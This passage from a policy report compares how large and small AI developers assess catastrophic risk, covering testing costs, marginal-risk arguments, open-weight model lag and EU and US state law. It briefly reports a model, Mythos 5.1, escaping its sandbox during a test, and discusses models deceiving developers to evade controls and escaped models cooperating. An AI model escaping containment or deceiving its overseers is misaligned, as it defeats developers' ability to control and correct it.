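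But these firms did the inexpensive parts. A company doesn't need a virologist to describe its training data, and Magic postponed its dangerous-capability evaluations. Their example shows that a start-up can afford documentation, but not that it can afford a panel of weapons experts.

The three developers with the best grades for risk assessment, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all have access to billions of dollars. Their grades may be better because thorough testing requires a lot of money, but these companies also build some of the most capable models, so they have the most reason to test them.

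### Which steps does money limit?

Money and staff matter most for the parts of an assessment that need rare skills or continuous work. The other parts depend mainly on whether managers want them done.

| Step | What it takes | Main limit for a small firm |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the risks | Time to read research and incident records | Priorities |
| Model how harm would happen | Some specialist advice | Priorities for a basic version, money for a detailed one |
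| Test with public question sets | An engineer and some computing time | Priorities |
| Test with experts or uplift trials | Specialists, laboratories and months of work | Money and staff |
| Compare the results with a threshold | A written rule | Priorities |
| Decide | Willingness to delay or cancel a release | Both |
| Report | Staff time | Priorities |
| Monitor after release | Classifiers and people to respond to incidents | Money and staff, though less with few users |

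Money affects the decision step because a delay costs more than the tests themselves. Suppose a start-up has $12 million in the bank and spends $1 million a month. Delaying its only product by two months would use up a sixth of that money, while a large company could cover the delay from other income. Hopkins and Booth say organisations like this start-up face greater "existential risk", meaning that the firm itself may not survive. Managers at larger companies resist delays too. In several of the studies Deng and colleagues reviewed, leaders pushed back when responsible AI work would cost money or hold up a launch.

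A company can fail to hire specialists even when its staff want to. Deng and colleagues cite two studies in which teams tried to involve outside experts in evaluating models, but their budgets were too small and they couldn't coordinate schedules. A small developer could have the same problem with virologists or chemical weapons experts, and a bigger budget would solve only part of it because there are few of them.

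A firm that can't afford those experts can still list risks, run some public benchmarks and set a threshold for seeking help. It can also publish its findings and say which tests it left out. Cohere did much of this for bias and security, so its decision to leave weapons out of its framework had more to do with its view of the evidence than with its budget.

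## Do fewer users or weaker models justify a lighter assessment?

A small developer has a better reason than cost for a lighter assessment if it has few users or its model is weaker than those people already use. Having few users limits the everyday harm its model can do, which justifies spending less on assessing harms that build up over many conversations, but it gives little protection against a terrorist or a criminal group. Having a weaker model justifies a lighter assessment only if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere, which is often untrue when a developer publishes its model's weights.

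### Harm that grows with use

A rough estimate of a diffuse harm (H) multiplies three numbers:

H = N × r × s

The total harm a service does in a given period is N × r × s, where N is the number of users, r is the share of them whom the model harms in that period, and s is the average severity of the harm. If a service has half as many users and nothing else changes, it does half as much harm.

OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*, so the estimate amounts to about 1.2 million people a week.

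The 0.15% is not the r in the formula, because it counts people in distress, not people whom ChatGPT harmed. Many of them would have been suicidal anyway, and a good reply may help. Estimating r also requires the share who get a harmful reply, which OpenAI did not publish. The shares of bad replies in this table are hypothetical:

| Service | Weekly users | Users showing these signs | Share who get a bad reply | People who get a bad reply |
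|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, October 2025 | 800 million | 1.2 million | 1% | 12,000 |
| Small service | 1 million | 1,500 | 10% | 150 |

The small service gives bad replies ten times as often but affects one-eightieth as many people. Even if all of its million users showed these signs, they would be fewer than the 1.2 million ChatGPT users who do.

A regulator with limited staff should therefore look at ChatGPT first. But a user in distress is ten times as likely to get a bad reply from the small service, and 150 people a week is reason enough for its developer to test for this. The rate could also be much higher for a companion app for lonely teenagers than for a general assistant.

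The 1.2 million figure is uncertain. OpenAI warns that these conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the result a lot. If its detection system wrongly flagged one user in 1,000, false alarms would account for two-thirds of the 1.2 million. The system also misses some people at risk.

### One capable attacker

A biological attack may need only one capable user. The text of the European Code, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists both risks that increase with a model's reach and "asymmetric" risks, in which a few people can cause disproportionate harm.

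A small user base also seems to make it less likely that a service has a capable and determined attacker among its users. If each user has a chance p of being one, the chance of at least one among N users is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Suppose p is one in 100 million. A service with 800 million users would have a 99.97% chance of having at least one such attacker, while a service with one million users would have about a 1% chance.

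The formula treats attackers as a random sample of the public, but attackers choose which model to use. A criminal group that gets refusals from ChatGPT can try smaller services until it finds one with weaker safeguards. A small developer with poor safeguards could therefore attract more attackers than its size suggests.

The risk of loss of control doesn't depend on having customers. Mythos 5.1 got out of its sandbox during a test, and a model that a developer uses only internally could do the same.

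A small firm can get some protection from knowing its customers. A developer with forty business clients can check who each of them is, which nobody can do for 800 million people. But this doesn't help once anyone can download the model, because the firm no longer controls who has access.

### What usage records reveal

Developers with many users also have more evidence about diffuse harms. They can search their records for signs that people are becoming dependent on a chatbot, for changes in how people work, or for linked accounts that spread propaganda.

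In its work on suicide and other mental health risks, for example, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what sensitive conversations look like and how its model should respond, and outside experts reviewed them. It then estimated how often such conversations occurred, retrained the model and measured again. Psychiatrists and psychologists also compared more than 1,800 responses from the new and older models.

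The clinicians found 52% fewer undesired answers from the new version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, an older model, in difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. OpenAI estimated that the rate of responses falling short of its standards in real use had dropped by 65%. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so some of the apparent improvement depends on which clinicians are judging. OpenAI also had an interest in showing progress, and outsiders can't check the conversations.

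A much smaller service could not measure such a change quickly. With 10,000 weekly users and the same 0.15% rate, it would have about 15 relevant users a week. Suppose its model replies badly to 10% of them and the developer wants to know whether retraining has halved that. By a rough calculation, the developer would need about 430 of these users before retraining and another 430 after to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Collecting each group would take the small service about 29 weeks and ChatGPT about four minutes.

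A firm that hosts no users, such as one that only publishes weights, has no conversations to search. It can still run the kind of test that OpenAI uses before release, in which the model responds to difficult scenarios that staff have prepared. The Code's drafters also suggest several ways to monitor a model after release that don't require access to conversations:

- Collect feedback through anonymous reporting channels and incident forms, and pay people who find flaws.
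- Watch software repositories, known malware, public forums and social media for signs of how people use the model.
- Talk regularly with the people it affects and support independent research on it.
- Record breaches of the model's licence and any incidents that follow.

Bommasani and colleagues recommend systems for reporting harmful events after release. Such a system could help small firms in particular if it pooled reports about many models. But a firm can't tell from a few reports how common a harm is unless it also knows roughly how many people use the model.

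### The argument from marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to some baseline. The developer of a weaker model can argue that attackers already have access to better ones, so its own model adds almost no risk.

Whether fewer users or a weaker model justify a lighter assessment depends on what the developer compares its model with. The baseline might be human experts, the models available in an earlier year, the developer's own previous model or a competitor's model. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) examined comparisons with competitors in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London non-profit. They found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with safety frameworks referred to such comparisons, explicitly or implicitly: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

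All six are large by revenue, so a small firm that uses this argument is following the industry's leaders. Their policies differ in how much they allow:

- **OpenAI** could lower its safeguards if another developer released a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. It would first have to confirm this rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It also promised to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.
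- **Anthropic** could lower its safeguards if a competitor's model made its own contribution to the risk small. It would then press the US government to regulate. This was in the policy that Anthropic replaced in February 2026.
- **Meta** treats a model as critical only if a catastrophe could not happen without that particular model.

If two companies had equally dangerous models and both applied Meta's rule, each could point to the other's model, and neither model would count as critical.

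A developer that wants to lower its safeguards on these grounds has to show that the other model is as capable, that its safeguards are weaker, and that the change won't meaningfully increase the total risk. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can do this reliably. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra protections because it couldn't tell whether its own model had crossed a threshold. A small firm would find it even harder to judge a competitor's model from public documents.

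Even with perfect information, lowering safeguards leaves the risk of misuse unchanged only under certain conditions:

| Condition | How it can fail | GovAI's view |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers know about the other dangerous model | They may know only the more famous one | Questionable |
| Attackers can switch to it easily | It may need special hardware or technical skill | Questionable |
| Using both models gives them no extra help | The models may have different strengths | Unlikely to hold |

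An obscure firm can meet the first condition more easily than a leading one. Most attackers have heard of ChatGPT, so they are unlikely to discover what AI can do through a little-known model. But having fewer users doesn't help a firm meet the third condition, because an attacker could use one model to plan an attack and another to write the code.

The argument doesn't work for diffuse harms, because every additional user of an unsafe model adds to the total harm. If a small chatbot gives someone dangerous medical advice, the advice is no less dangerous to that person because a larger chatbot gives it to others.

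The argument is also weak for loss of control. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is 1.99%. Williams and colleagues think the combined risk could be worse, because escaped models might exchange code or strategies.

Small increases can also add up. Suppose ten developers in turn each accept a risk 5% higher than the last developer did. Each can correctly call its own increase small, but the risk ends up 63% higher than at the start. A single careless company could have a similar effect much faster if its competitors lowered their safeguards to match.

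Other industries rarely let a company lower its safety standards because a competitor's are lower. Williams and colleagues point out that an aviation company could hardly persuade a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. European transport regulation also uses a comparison, but it requires a new system to be at least as safe as the state of the art. Most of the AI companies' policies contain no such requirement, though OpenAI's promise to remain more careful than the competitor partly serves as one.

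### How the European Code treats weaker models

The European Code allows a limited version of the marginal-risk argument. A developer can skip some work if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, and it makes this comparison separately for each systemic risk.

Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code, a reference model must meet three conditions:

1. It has been through a full assessment that found its risks acceptable, and the EU's AI Office has received the report. A model that was already on the market when the Code's safety chapter came out also qualifies.
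2. The developer making the comparison knows enough about the reference model's design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards.
3. There are no other good reasons to think its risks are unacceptable.

The developer must also not foresee the new model causing harm in any way that is materially different from the reference model. On benchmarks of general ability and of the specific risk, the new model must score no higher than the reference model, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. It must have no known differences, such as weaker safeguards, that would make it materially more dangerous. If the developer is unsure about the reference model or its own measurements, it must allow a wide enough safety margin.

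A developer that meets these conditions doesn't have to use independent testers for that risk before release, or give outside evaluators free access to the model afterwards. If its model qualifies for every risk it has identified, the developer can also stop sending the AI Office an updated report every six months. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that the developer doesn't have to publish summaries of its framework and model report.

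The developer still has considerable work to do. It has to identify the risks, run the benchmarks and explain in its report why both models qualify. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

In practice, these rules mainly help companies with several models. A speaker in the talk *The EU Code of Practice* gave the example of a company releasing Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. Once the company had shown that Opus, the most capable, was safe, it would have little extra work to do for the other two if they had similar safeguards.

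A small firm with one model would probably need to use another company's model as its reference, which is difficult because the firm must know enough about that model. The Code presumes that it does if it has all the information needed to assess the model fully, including the weights. Anthropic and OpenAI don't give competitors this information about their closed models, so a start-up probably couldn't use Opus as a reference just because its own model was weaker.

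An older open-weight model may be easier to use as a reference. DeepSeek released an updated version of R1 in May 2025, before the Code's safety chapter came out, so it could qualify if it was on the European market and the developer using it knew enough about how it was built. But newer models soon become more capable than such a reference. On the research institute Epoch AI's index of general capability, R1 scores 142.2, while Z.ai's GLM-5.1, from April 2026, scores 149.9.

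The Code goes further on security by exempting a developer from protecting a model's weights against theft if anyone can download a more capable model. This is a sound use of marginal risk, because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model. But the exemption covers only theft, so the developer must still consider what its own users could do with the model.

### How far behind are weaker models?

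Open-weight models are a good test of the marginal-risk argument because outsiders can measure them directly. Epoch AI estimated that the best open models were on average four months behind the best closed ones between January and May 2026. The average gap was 8 points on Epoch's index, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

For each day in that period, Epoch took the best open model so far and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, it repeatedly resampled the benchmark results and counted the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. This test is generous, and the lag grew to six months when Epoch required the open model's central score to be higher.

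The lag can look even longer for an individual model. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6, between GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5). Judged by those scores alone, it was five to eight months behind.

The true lag could be longer than Epoch's average. Leading companies keep some of their best models unreleased. Open models also tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, possibly because their developers put more effort into raising public scores. *How far behind are open models* suggests that the gap is almost twice what public benchmarks show. But private testers often use open models through outside hosting companies, and if those hosts run the models badly, the gap looks larger than it is.

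The lag also depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly. Hacking matters more for catastrophic risk, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lag in hacking in July 2026. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

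The US government's testing centre similarly found GLM-5.2's overall ability comparable to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released about half a year earlier, in December 2025 (CAISI, 2026).

A developer about half a year behind the leader has more time to prepare its tests, but little reason to skip them. The level of ability at which a model becomes dangerous stays roughly the same as models improve, so the developer will reach it about six months after the leader does. If AISI's range also applied to Astra, the Critical-level model that OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, an open model with similar abilities would arrive between January and April 2027. This is a rough projection from only two open models, but a leading developer of open models should plan for it.

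Firms whose models are years behind have a much stronger case for a lighter assessment. The original GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, scored about 126 on Epoch's index, and Kimi K2.6 scores more than 25 points higher. Anyone can download Kimi, so a start-up whose new model only matched the original GPT-4 would give most attackers little they don't already have. It could reasonably run a few basic tests and wait for a capability trigger like Magic's before doing more.

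A developer can be small by revenue and still be close to the frontier. According to CAISI, Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025, less than a fortieth of Anthropic's. Low training compute isn't a reliable sign of a weak model either. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. That is below the European threshold, but the model scores within two points of GPT-5.

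### Why an open release can add risk

A weaker model can increase total risk if attackers can use more of its ability. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) explains that people can download a model like GLM-5.2, remove its safety controls, train it for a particular task and run it without a provider. Claude and ChatGPT users have to go through a company that can refuse requests, monitor conversations and close accounts.

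The right baseline is therefore the most help an attacker can get, which may be less than the most capable model could give. Suppose a leading model has a capability of 100 on some scale, but its safeguards limit attackers to 60. Another developer then publishes an open model with a capability of 85 and safeguards that attackers can remove. The most help attackers can get rises from 60 to 85, even though the open model is less capable than the leading one.

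In this example, a second open model with a capability of 80 would add little risk, unless attackers could gain much by combining the two. The marginal-risk argument is weakest for the first developer to publish weights at a new level of capability, and stronger for later ones.

CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when Z.ai released it, so Z.ai probably had no equally capable open model to use as a baseline. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an evaluation that found GLM-5.2 only months behind the leaders in ability but much further behind in safety.

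Attackers get some help from closed models too, since Astra's safeguards sometimes failed in OpenAI's own tests. But OpenAI can fix those safeguards for every user at once.

Open weights also have benefits. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that users can adapt open-weight models to their needs and collaborate more easily. People who defend computer systems can use the same models. Researchers at the security company Graphistry found GLM-5.2 on a par with leading American models at investigating cyberattacks, according to Axios.

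Whether defenders or attackers benefit more depends partly on timing. While only closed models have a new hacking ability, defenders can use them to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get an unrestricted version. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's warning that defenders have less time to prepare as the lag between closed and open models shrinks. In the tests it covers, open models were also much cheaper to run, which would help attackers as well as defenders.

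How a developer releases its model should therefore affect how much testing it does. Under the Code, safeguards must be robust enough for the planned release method, including against people who retrain the model to remove them. One option the drafters list is to hold back the weights at first and give access through the developer's own service. This gives a small firm time to see how people misuse the model while it can still block them. Before publishing the weights, the firm should also test a version with its refusals removed, because attackers will be able to make one.

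## What does the law demand of each, and does it change what they assess?

Legal pressure is the third common explanation for the gap between large and small developers. California, New York and Illinois require only companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to assess catastrophic risk, so most small firms have no legal reason to start. The EU classifies models regardless of revenue, so a start-up with a powerful model has nearly all the same obligations as a large company. Some evidence suggests these laws have changed which risks companies write about, but most of it concerns large companies and reveals little about their tests.

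### Duties under the EU AI Act

The AI Act has two tiers of duties for developers of general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the lower tier normally begins at 10²³ FLOP for models that generate language, images or video. Developers in this tier must document the model, inform companies that build on it, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data, but they don't have to test for dangerous capabilities.

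The upper tier covers models with systemic risk. A model is presumed to belong to it if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. This lets the Commission include a dangerous model trained with less compute.

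A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model passing the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. In the notification, it can argue that the model is less capable than its compute suggests. The extra duties apply from the moment the model passes the threshold. If the Commission accepts the argument, they end when it informs the developer; otherwise they continue. A small firm that used a lot of compute on a mediocre model can therefore be released from these duties, but only after it persuades the Commission.

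Developers in the upper tier have four additional duties:

- Evaluate the model with standardised methods and up-to-date tools, including attempts to make it misbehave.
- Assess and reduce systemic risks that could come from developing, releasing or using it.
- Track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay.
- Protect the model and the hardware it runs on.

Publishing a model's weights exempts its developer from some lower-tier duties but not from any of the systemic-risk duties. A developer can show that it complies by following the Code of Practice, which eases some requirements for small firms, or by persuading the Commission that another method is adequate.

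These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission has enforced them with fines only since 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, the Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself, require safeguards, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

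The maximum fine is €15 million for a company with a turnover below €500 million, and 3% of turnover for a larger one. A small firm in the upper tier can therefore lose a larger share of its turnover than a large firm can. A firm with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to 15% of it, compared with 3% for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. The Commission may well ask for much less than the maximum.

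### Duties in three American states

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and a substantial amendment on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the amendment replaced much of the text with California's. The original covered only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost of more than $100 million. The final version uses California's definition instead and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

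Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. The law goes further than the other two by requiring yearly independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

New York and Illinois share California's definition of catastrophic risk and its two thresholds. The threshold for a frontier developer is 10²⁶ operations, and a large frontier developer must also meet a threshold of $500 million in revenue. The table lists what each group must do. It is based on the text of SB 53 in AGORA, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the engrossed version that preceded the governor's signature.

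| Duty | Frontier developer with $500 million or less | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new frontier model | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Protect whistleblowers (California and Illinois) | Yes | Yes, and offer an anonymous channel |
| Publish and follow a frontier safety framework | No | Yes, from 2028 in Illinois |
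| Publish summaries of risk assessments and their results | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |
| File a disclosure statement and share the state's costs (New York and Illinois) | No | Yes |
| Pay for a yearly independent audit (Illinois) | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Civil penalty per violation | None | Up to $1 million, rising to $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois |

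Every frontier developer must publish some basic facts: its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. None of these facts concerns risks or testing, so a start-up could write the document in an afternoon.

The duty to report incidents is also lighter than it sounds. Most types of reportable incident involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such deception. Anthropic probably would not have had to report Mythos 5.1's low-severity escape from its sandbox. California allows 15 days for a report, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours.

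The law requires much more of large developers than of small ones, but large developers still choose their own tests. California requires a framework that describes how the company "approaches" ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside testers, internal use and the security of model weights. New York requires the company to describe its approach "in detail". Neither state sets a minimum standard for a biology test or specifies where a company must put a threshold.

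Once a company has published a framework, however, it has to follow it. Attorneys general can seek penalties from a large developer that breaks its own commitments, which gives those commitments legal force for the first time. The risk of penalties also gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording, since a company can be penalised for missing a quarterly uplift trial it promised to run, but probably not if it only promised to "consider" running one.

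That is less of a worry for the leaders because the penalties are small relative to their revenue. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million about every 16 minutes. The Commission could fine it up to roughly three per cent of its annual revenue, which would be about $138 million on 2025 figures.

### The Illinois audit

From 2028, a large developer in Illinois must hire an auditor every year. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets unredacted copies of everything the law requires the developer to publish. The developer then has 30 days to put a summary and a redacted copy of the report on its website.

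The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law and its own framework, and examines its internal controls. The law doesn't require the auditor to test the models. A company with a weak framework could therefore pass easily, but outsiders would at least learn whether it had followed that framework, which nobody can reliably tell from a system card.

California's legislators also considered requiring outside audits but left the requirement out of SB 53. A 2025 draft of the bill would have started the audits in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Illinois requires audits to start two years earlier, in 2028.

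Law firms disagree about how much the three states' laws differ. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the laws as substantially harmonised and, in effect, a national standard, because developers of advanced models will operate in these states anyway. Levi and colleagues see another piece of an emerging patchwork. Davis Wright Tremaine is right about which companies have to assess catastrophic risk, since the definitions match almost word for word.

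### Four developers under the four laws

The table assumes that the three smaller firms have no rich parent company and that each developer offers its model in the EU and all three states in 2028, when all the main duties will have started.

| Developer | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giant with a frontier model above 10²⁶ FLOP | All systemic-risk duties | Framework, risk summaries, incident reports | As California, plus a disclosure statement and fees | As New York, plus whistleblower duties and an audit |
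| Start-up with $100 million revenue and a model trained on 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | All systemic-risk duties, unless the Commission accepts its objections | Basic facts, incident reports, honest statements, whistleblower protection | As California, without whistleblower protection | As California |
| Firm that fine-tunes another developer's model | Usually none, but all systemic-risk duties if it makes a very large change to a systemic-risk model | Probably none | Probably none | Probably none, though the wording is less clear |
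| Firm that cheaply distils a strong model | Lower-tier duties above 10²³ FLOP, more if the Commission designates the model | None | None | None |

The start-up has trained its model with 30 times the compute at which European law presumes systemic risk, and three times the American threshold. It must run evaluations and assess systemic risks in Europe, but in the United States it can release the model without testing whether the model can help with weapons, because the company's revenue is a fifth of the amount that would make it a "large" developer.

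A fast-growing firm can go months without counting as large after its revenue jumps, because the states look at revenue in the previous calendar year. If the start-up's revenue jumped to $2 billion during 2028, it would not count as large until January 2029. Illinois would then give it 90 days before its first audit requirement began.

Under the Commission's rule of thumb, a firm that fine-tunes a model becomes a provider in its own right if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For the start-up's model, that threshold would be 10²⁶ operations. A firm that fine-tuned it with 10²³ operations, about 0.03% of the original compute, would have no obligations as a provider. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) notes that the Commission expects few current modifications to reach the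 threshold.

When the original model's compute is secret, the Commission uses a substitute threshold. For a systemic-risk model, this is a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. A firm that used 4 × 10²⁴ operations to modify the start-up's model would therefore owe all the systemic-risk duties if the start-up had kept its compute secret, but none of them if it had published the figure.

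A larger problem is that compute is a poor measure of how dangerous a modification is. Someone can train an open-weight model to stop refusing harmful requests using a tiny fraction of the original training compute, and neither the European rule nor the American laws would treat that person as the developer of a dangerous model.

A firm that does only a little fine-tuning of a frontier model should not count as a frontier developer in California or New York. Both states, like Illinois, count the original training run as well as later fine-tuning towards a model's 10²⁶ operations, but they define a frontier developer by the compute that "the person has used". Illinois leaves out those words, though its legislators probably meant the same thing, since the rest of the definition closely follows California's.

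A distiller trains a new model on a stronger model's answers and can copy much of its ability at a small fraction of the cost. Bommasani and colleagues list distillation and large-scale synthetic data among the techniques that make compute hard to count, because it isn't clear how much of the stronger model's training to include. Technology's Legal Edge reads the Commission's guidelines as keeping smaller variants of a large model in the lower tier, which requires no risk assessment. The Commission would have to designate a distiller's model as posing systemic risk to require an assessment below 10²⁵ operations, and the three states have no such power.

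California's legislators acknowledged this gap in SB 53. They wrote that models developed by smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need another law. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions, though only the legislature can change them.

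### The case for each kind of threshold

Bommasani and colleagues sort the possible thresholds into four kinds and advise lawmakers to choose one that fits the law's purpose. For example, a law can exempt small businesses to encourage start-ups, but testing for a dangerous ability makes more sense if the aim is to prevent its misuse.

| Threshold | Case for it | What it misses | Which of the four developers it would cover |
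|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, such as revenue or staff | Spares firms that can't afford the work | Small firms with powerful models | The giant |
| Cost, such as training compute | Developers can estimate it before training, and computing providers may be able to check it | Abilities gained cheaply, and how people use the model | The giant and the start-up |
| Model, such as a score on a hacking test | Measures the danger itself | Dangers without a trusted test | Any of them, if its model is capable enough |
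| Impact, such as users or use in hiring | Reflects how many people a model affects | Rare but catastrophic misuse, and open models whose users nobody can count | Any of them, if enough people depend on its model |

Other regulators already use all four. American workplace safety rules partly exempt businesses with ten or fewer employees from keeping injury records. The Clean Air Act requires permits for plants that emit more than a certain tonnage of pollution, and toy makers have to keep lead below 100 parts per million. The EU's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

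The toy rule works because laboratories agree on how to measure lead, but there is no agreed way yet to measure whether a model can help with a biological weapon. If the threshold is based on what a model can do, a small developer also has to test its model to find out whether the law requires testing. A developer that runs this test alone has a reason not to try very hard. Citing experience with an earlier AI rule in New York, Bommasani and colleagues warn that a law can fail when companies decide for themselves whether it applies to them.

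An impact threshold is equally awkward, because a developer can hardly change how it selected its training data once millions of people are using the model. Such a threshold suits diffuse harms that build up with use, but it would help little against a single attacker.

Compute avoids most of these practical problems, which is why lawmakers like it. Bommasani and colleagues would use it only as a first filter, to find developers to examine more closely. The EU comes fairly close to this. Compute creates a presumption of systemic risk, which a developer can contest, and the Commission can add models that the filter missed, based on their benchmark results or number of users.

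The states combine their thresholds in the opposite way. A developer must assess catastrophic risk only if it meets both the compute and revenue thresholds, so adding the revenue threshold can only reduce the number of developers covered. It exempts the start-up but does not bring in the distiller. A company with $2 billion in revenue and a model trained on 5 × 10²⁵ operations is also exempt, although it could easily pay for an assessment and the EU would require one.

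### A risk that OpenAI dropped and took up again

The clearest sign that law affects what companies assess comes from OpenAI. In *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* (Future of Being Human), Maynard, an academic who studies risk, compares safety and compliance documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026.

OpenAI's first framework, published in December 2023, tracked four categories of risk. One was persuasion, meaning the use of a model to change people's beliefs, which was rated on its own scale from low to critical. OpenAI removed this category in April 2025. The new version concentrated on severe harms, defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its usage policies and investigations of misuse, for which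 it had published no thresholds.

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet its obligations under California's law and the AI Act. This one covers harmful manipulation, including influence operations and election interference. OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and less developed than its work on other risks.

Maynard found little evidence that the danger had suddenly grown in between, and concludes that regulators had begun to influence the list. Across the four companies, he thinks a company tends to keep a risk in its own framework if the risk is severe, easy to measure and audit, and can be managed without putting the company at a competitive disadvantage. Manipulation meets several of these criteria poorly, and most voluntary frameworks leave it out.

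From the legal texts, we can go further than Maynard and conclude that if law brought the category back, it was almost certainly European law. A campaign to mislead voters fits none of the three forms of catastrophic risk in California's definition, but harmful manipulation is one of the four risks named in the European Code, which OpenAI signed.

California's law could also change how severe a harm must be before a company considers it, because it requires large developers to consider smaller disasters than OpenAI's April 2025 definition did. If a model helped someone carry out a chemical attack that killed 200 people, the death toll would be below OpenAI's threshold but four times California's threshold of 50.

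Maynard's study is a preprint. Claude Fable 5, a model made by one of the four companies he compares, wrote a draft, which he then revised for three days. The more important limit is that he compared the companies' documents, not the work they did. OpenAI may have investigated manipulation throughout the thirteen months when the category was missing, and a company can add a heading to a compliance document without running a new test.

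OpenAI could instead have taken up persuasion again because models had become more persuasive. When Shanghai AI Lab tested recent models in July 2025, it put most of them in its early-warning zone for persuasion. But greater persuasiveness would not explain why OpenAI returned to the subject in a document written for regulators.

### Evidence that the law changed little

Many frameworks are older than the legal duties that now apply to them. Magic, Naver, Cohere and G42 all published theirs months before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began and before California passed its law. They were ostensibly responding to the promise they had made in Seoul. The California and New York legislatures both acknowledged in their findings that the major developers were already writing frameworks voluntarily. This suggests that the two states mostly made an existing practice mandatory.

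The early dates don't rule out legal pressure. The EU had already adopted the AI Act, and companies often write voluntary policies when they expect regulation, partly to influence it. This makes it hard to tell whether a company made a promise sincerely or because it expected a law.

Scores on the Future of Life Institute's index also suggest that California's law did not quickly lead companies to assess more. The law took effect in January 2026, between two editions of the index. From one edition to the next, the three leaders' average score hardly changed, and the average of the other five companies graded both times fell.

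But the comparison is a weak test, partly because the indicators and survey responses changed. The second edition also covers evidence only up to June, two months before the Commission could fine anyone. Three of the five companies whose average fell are Chinese, so California's law may have had little influence on them.

Meta improved, with a new and more detailed framework. It had refused to sign the European Code, so if a law prompted this, it was more likely California's. Meta may also have been responding to its low grade in the previous edition, or the change may have been an ordinary revision.

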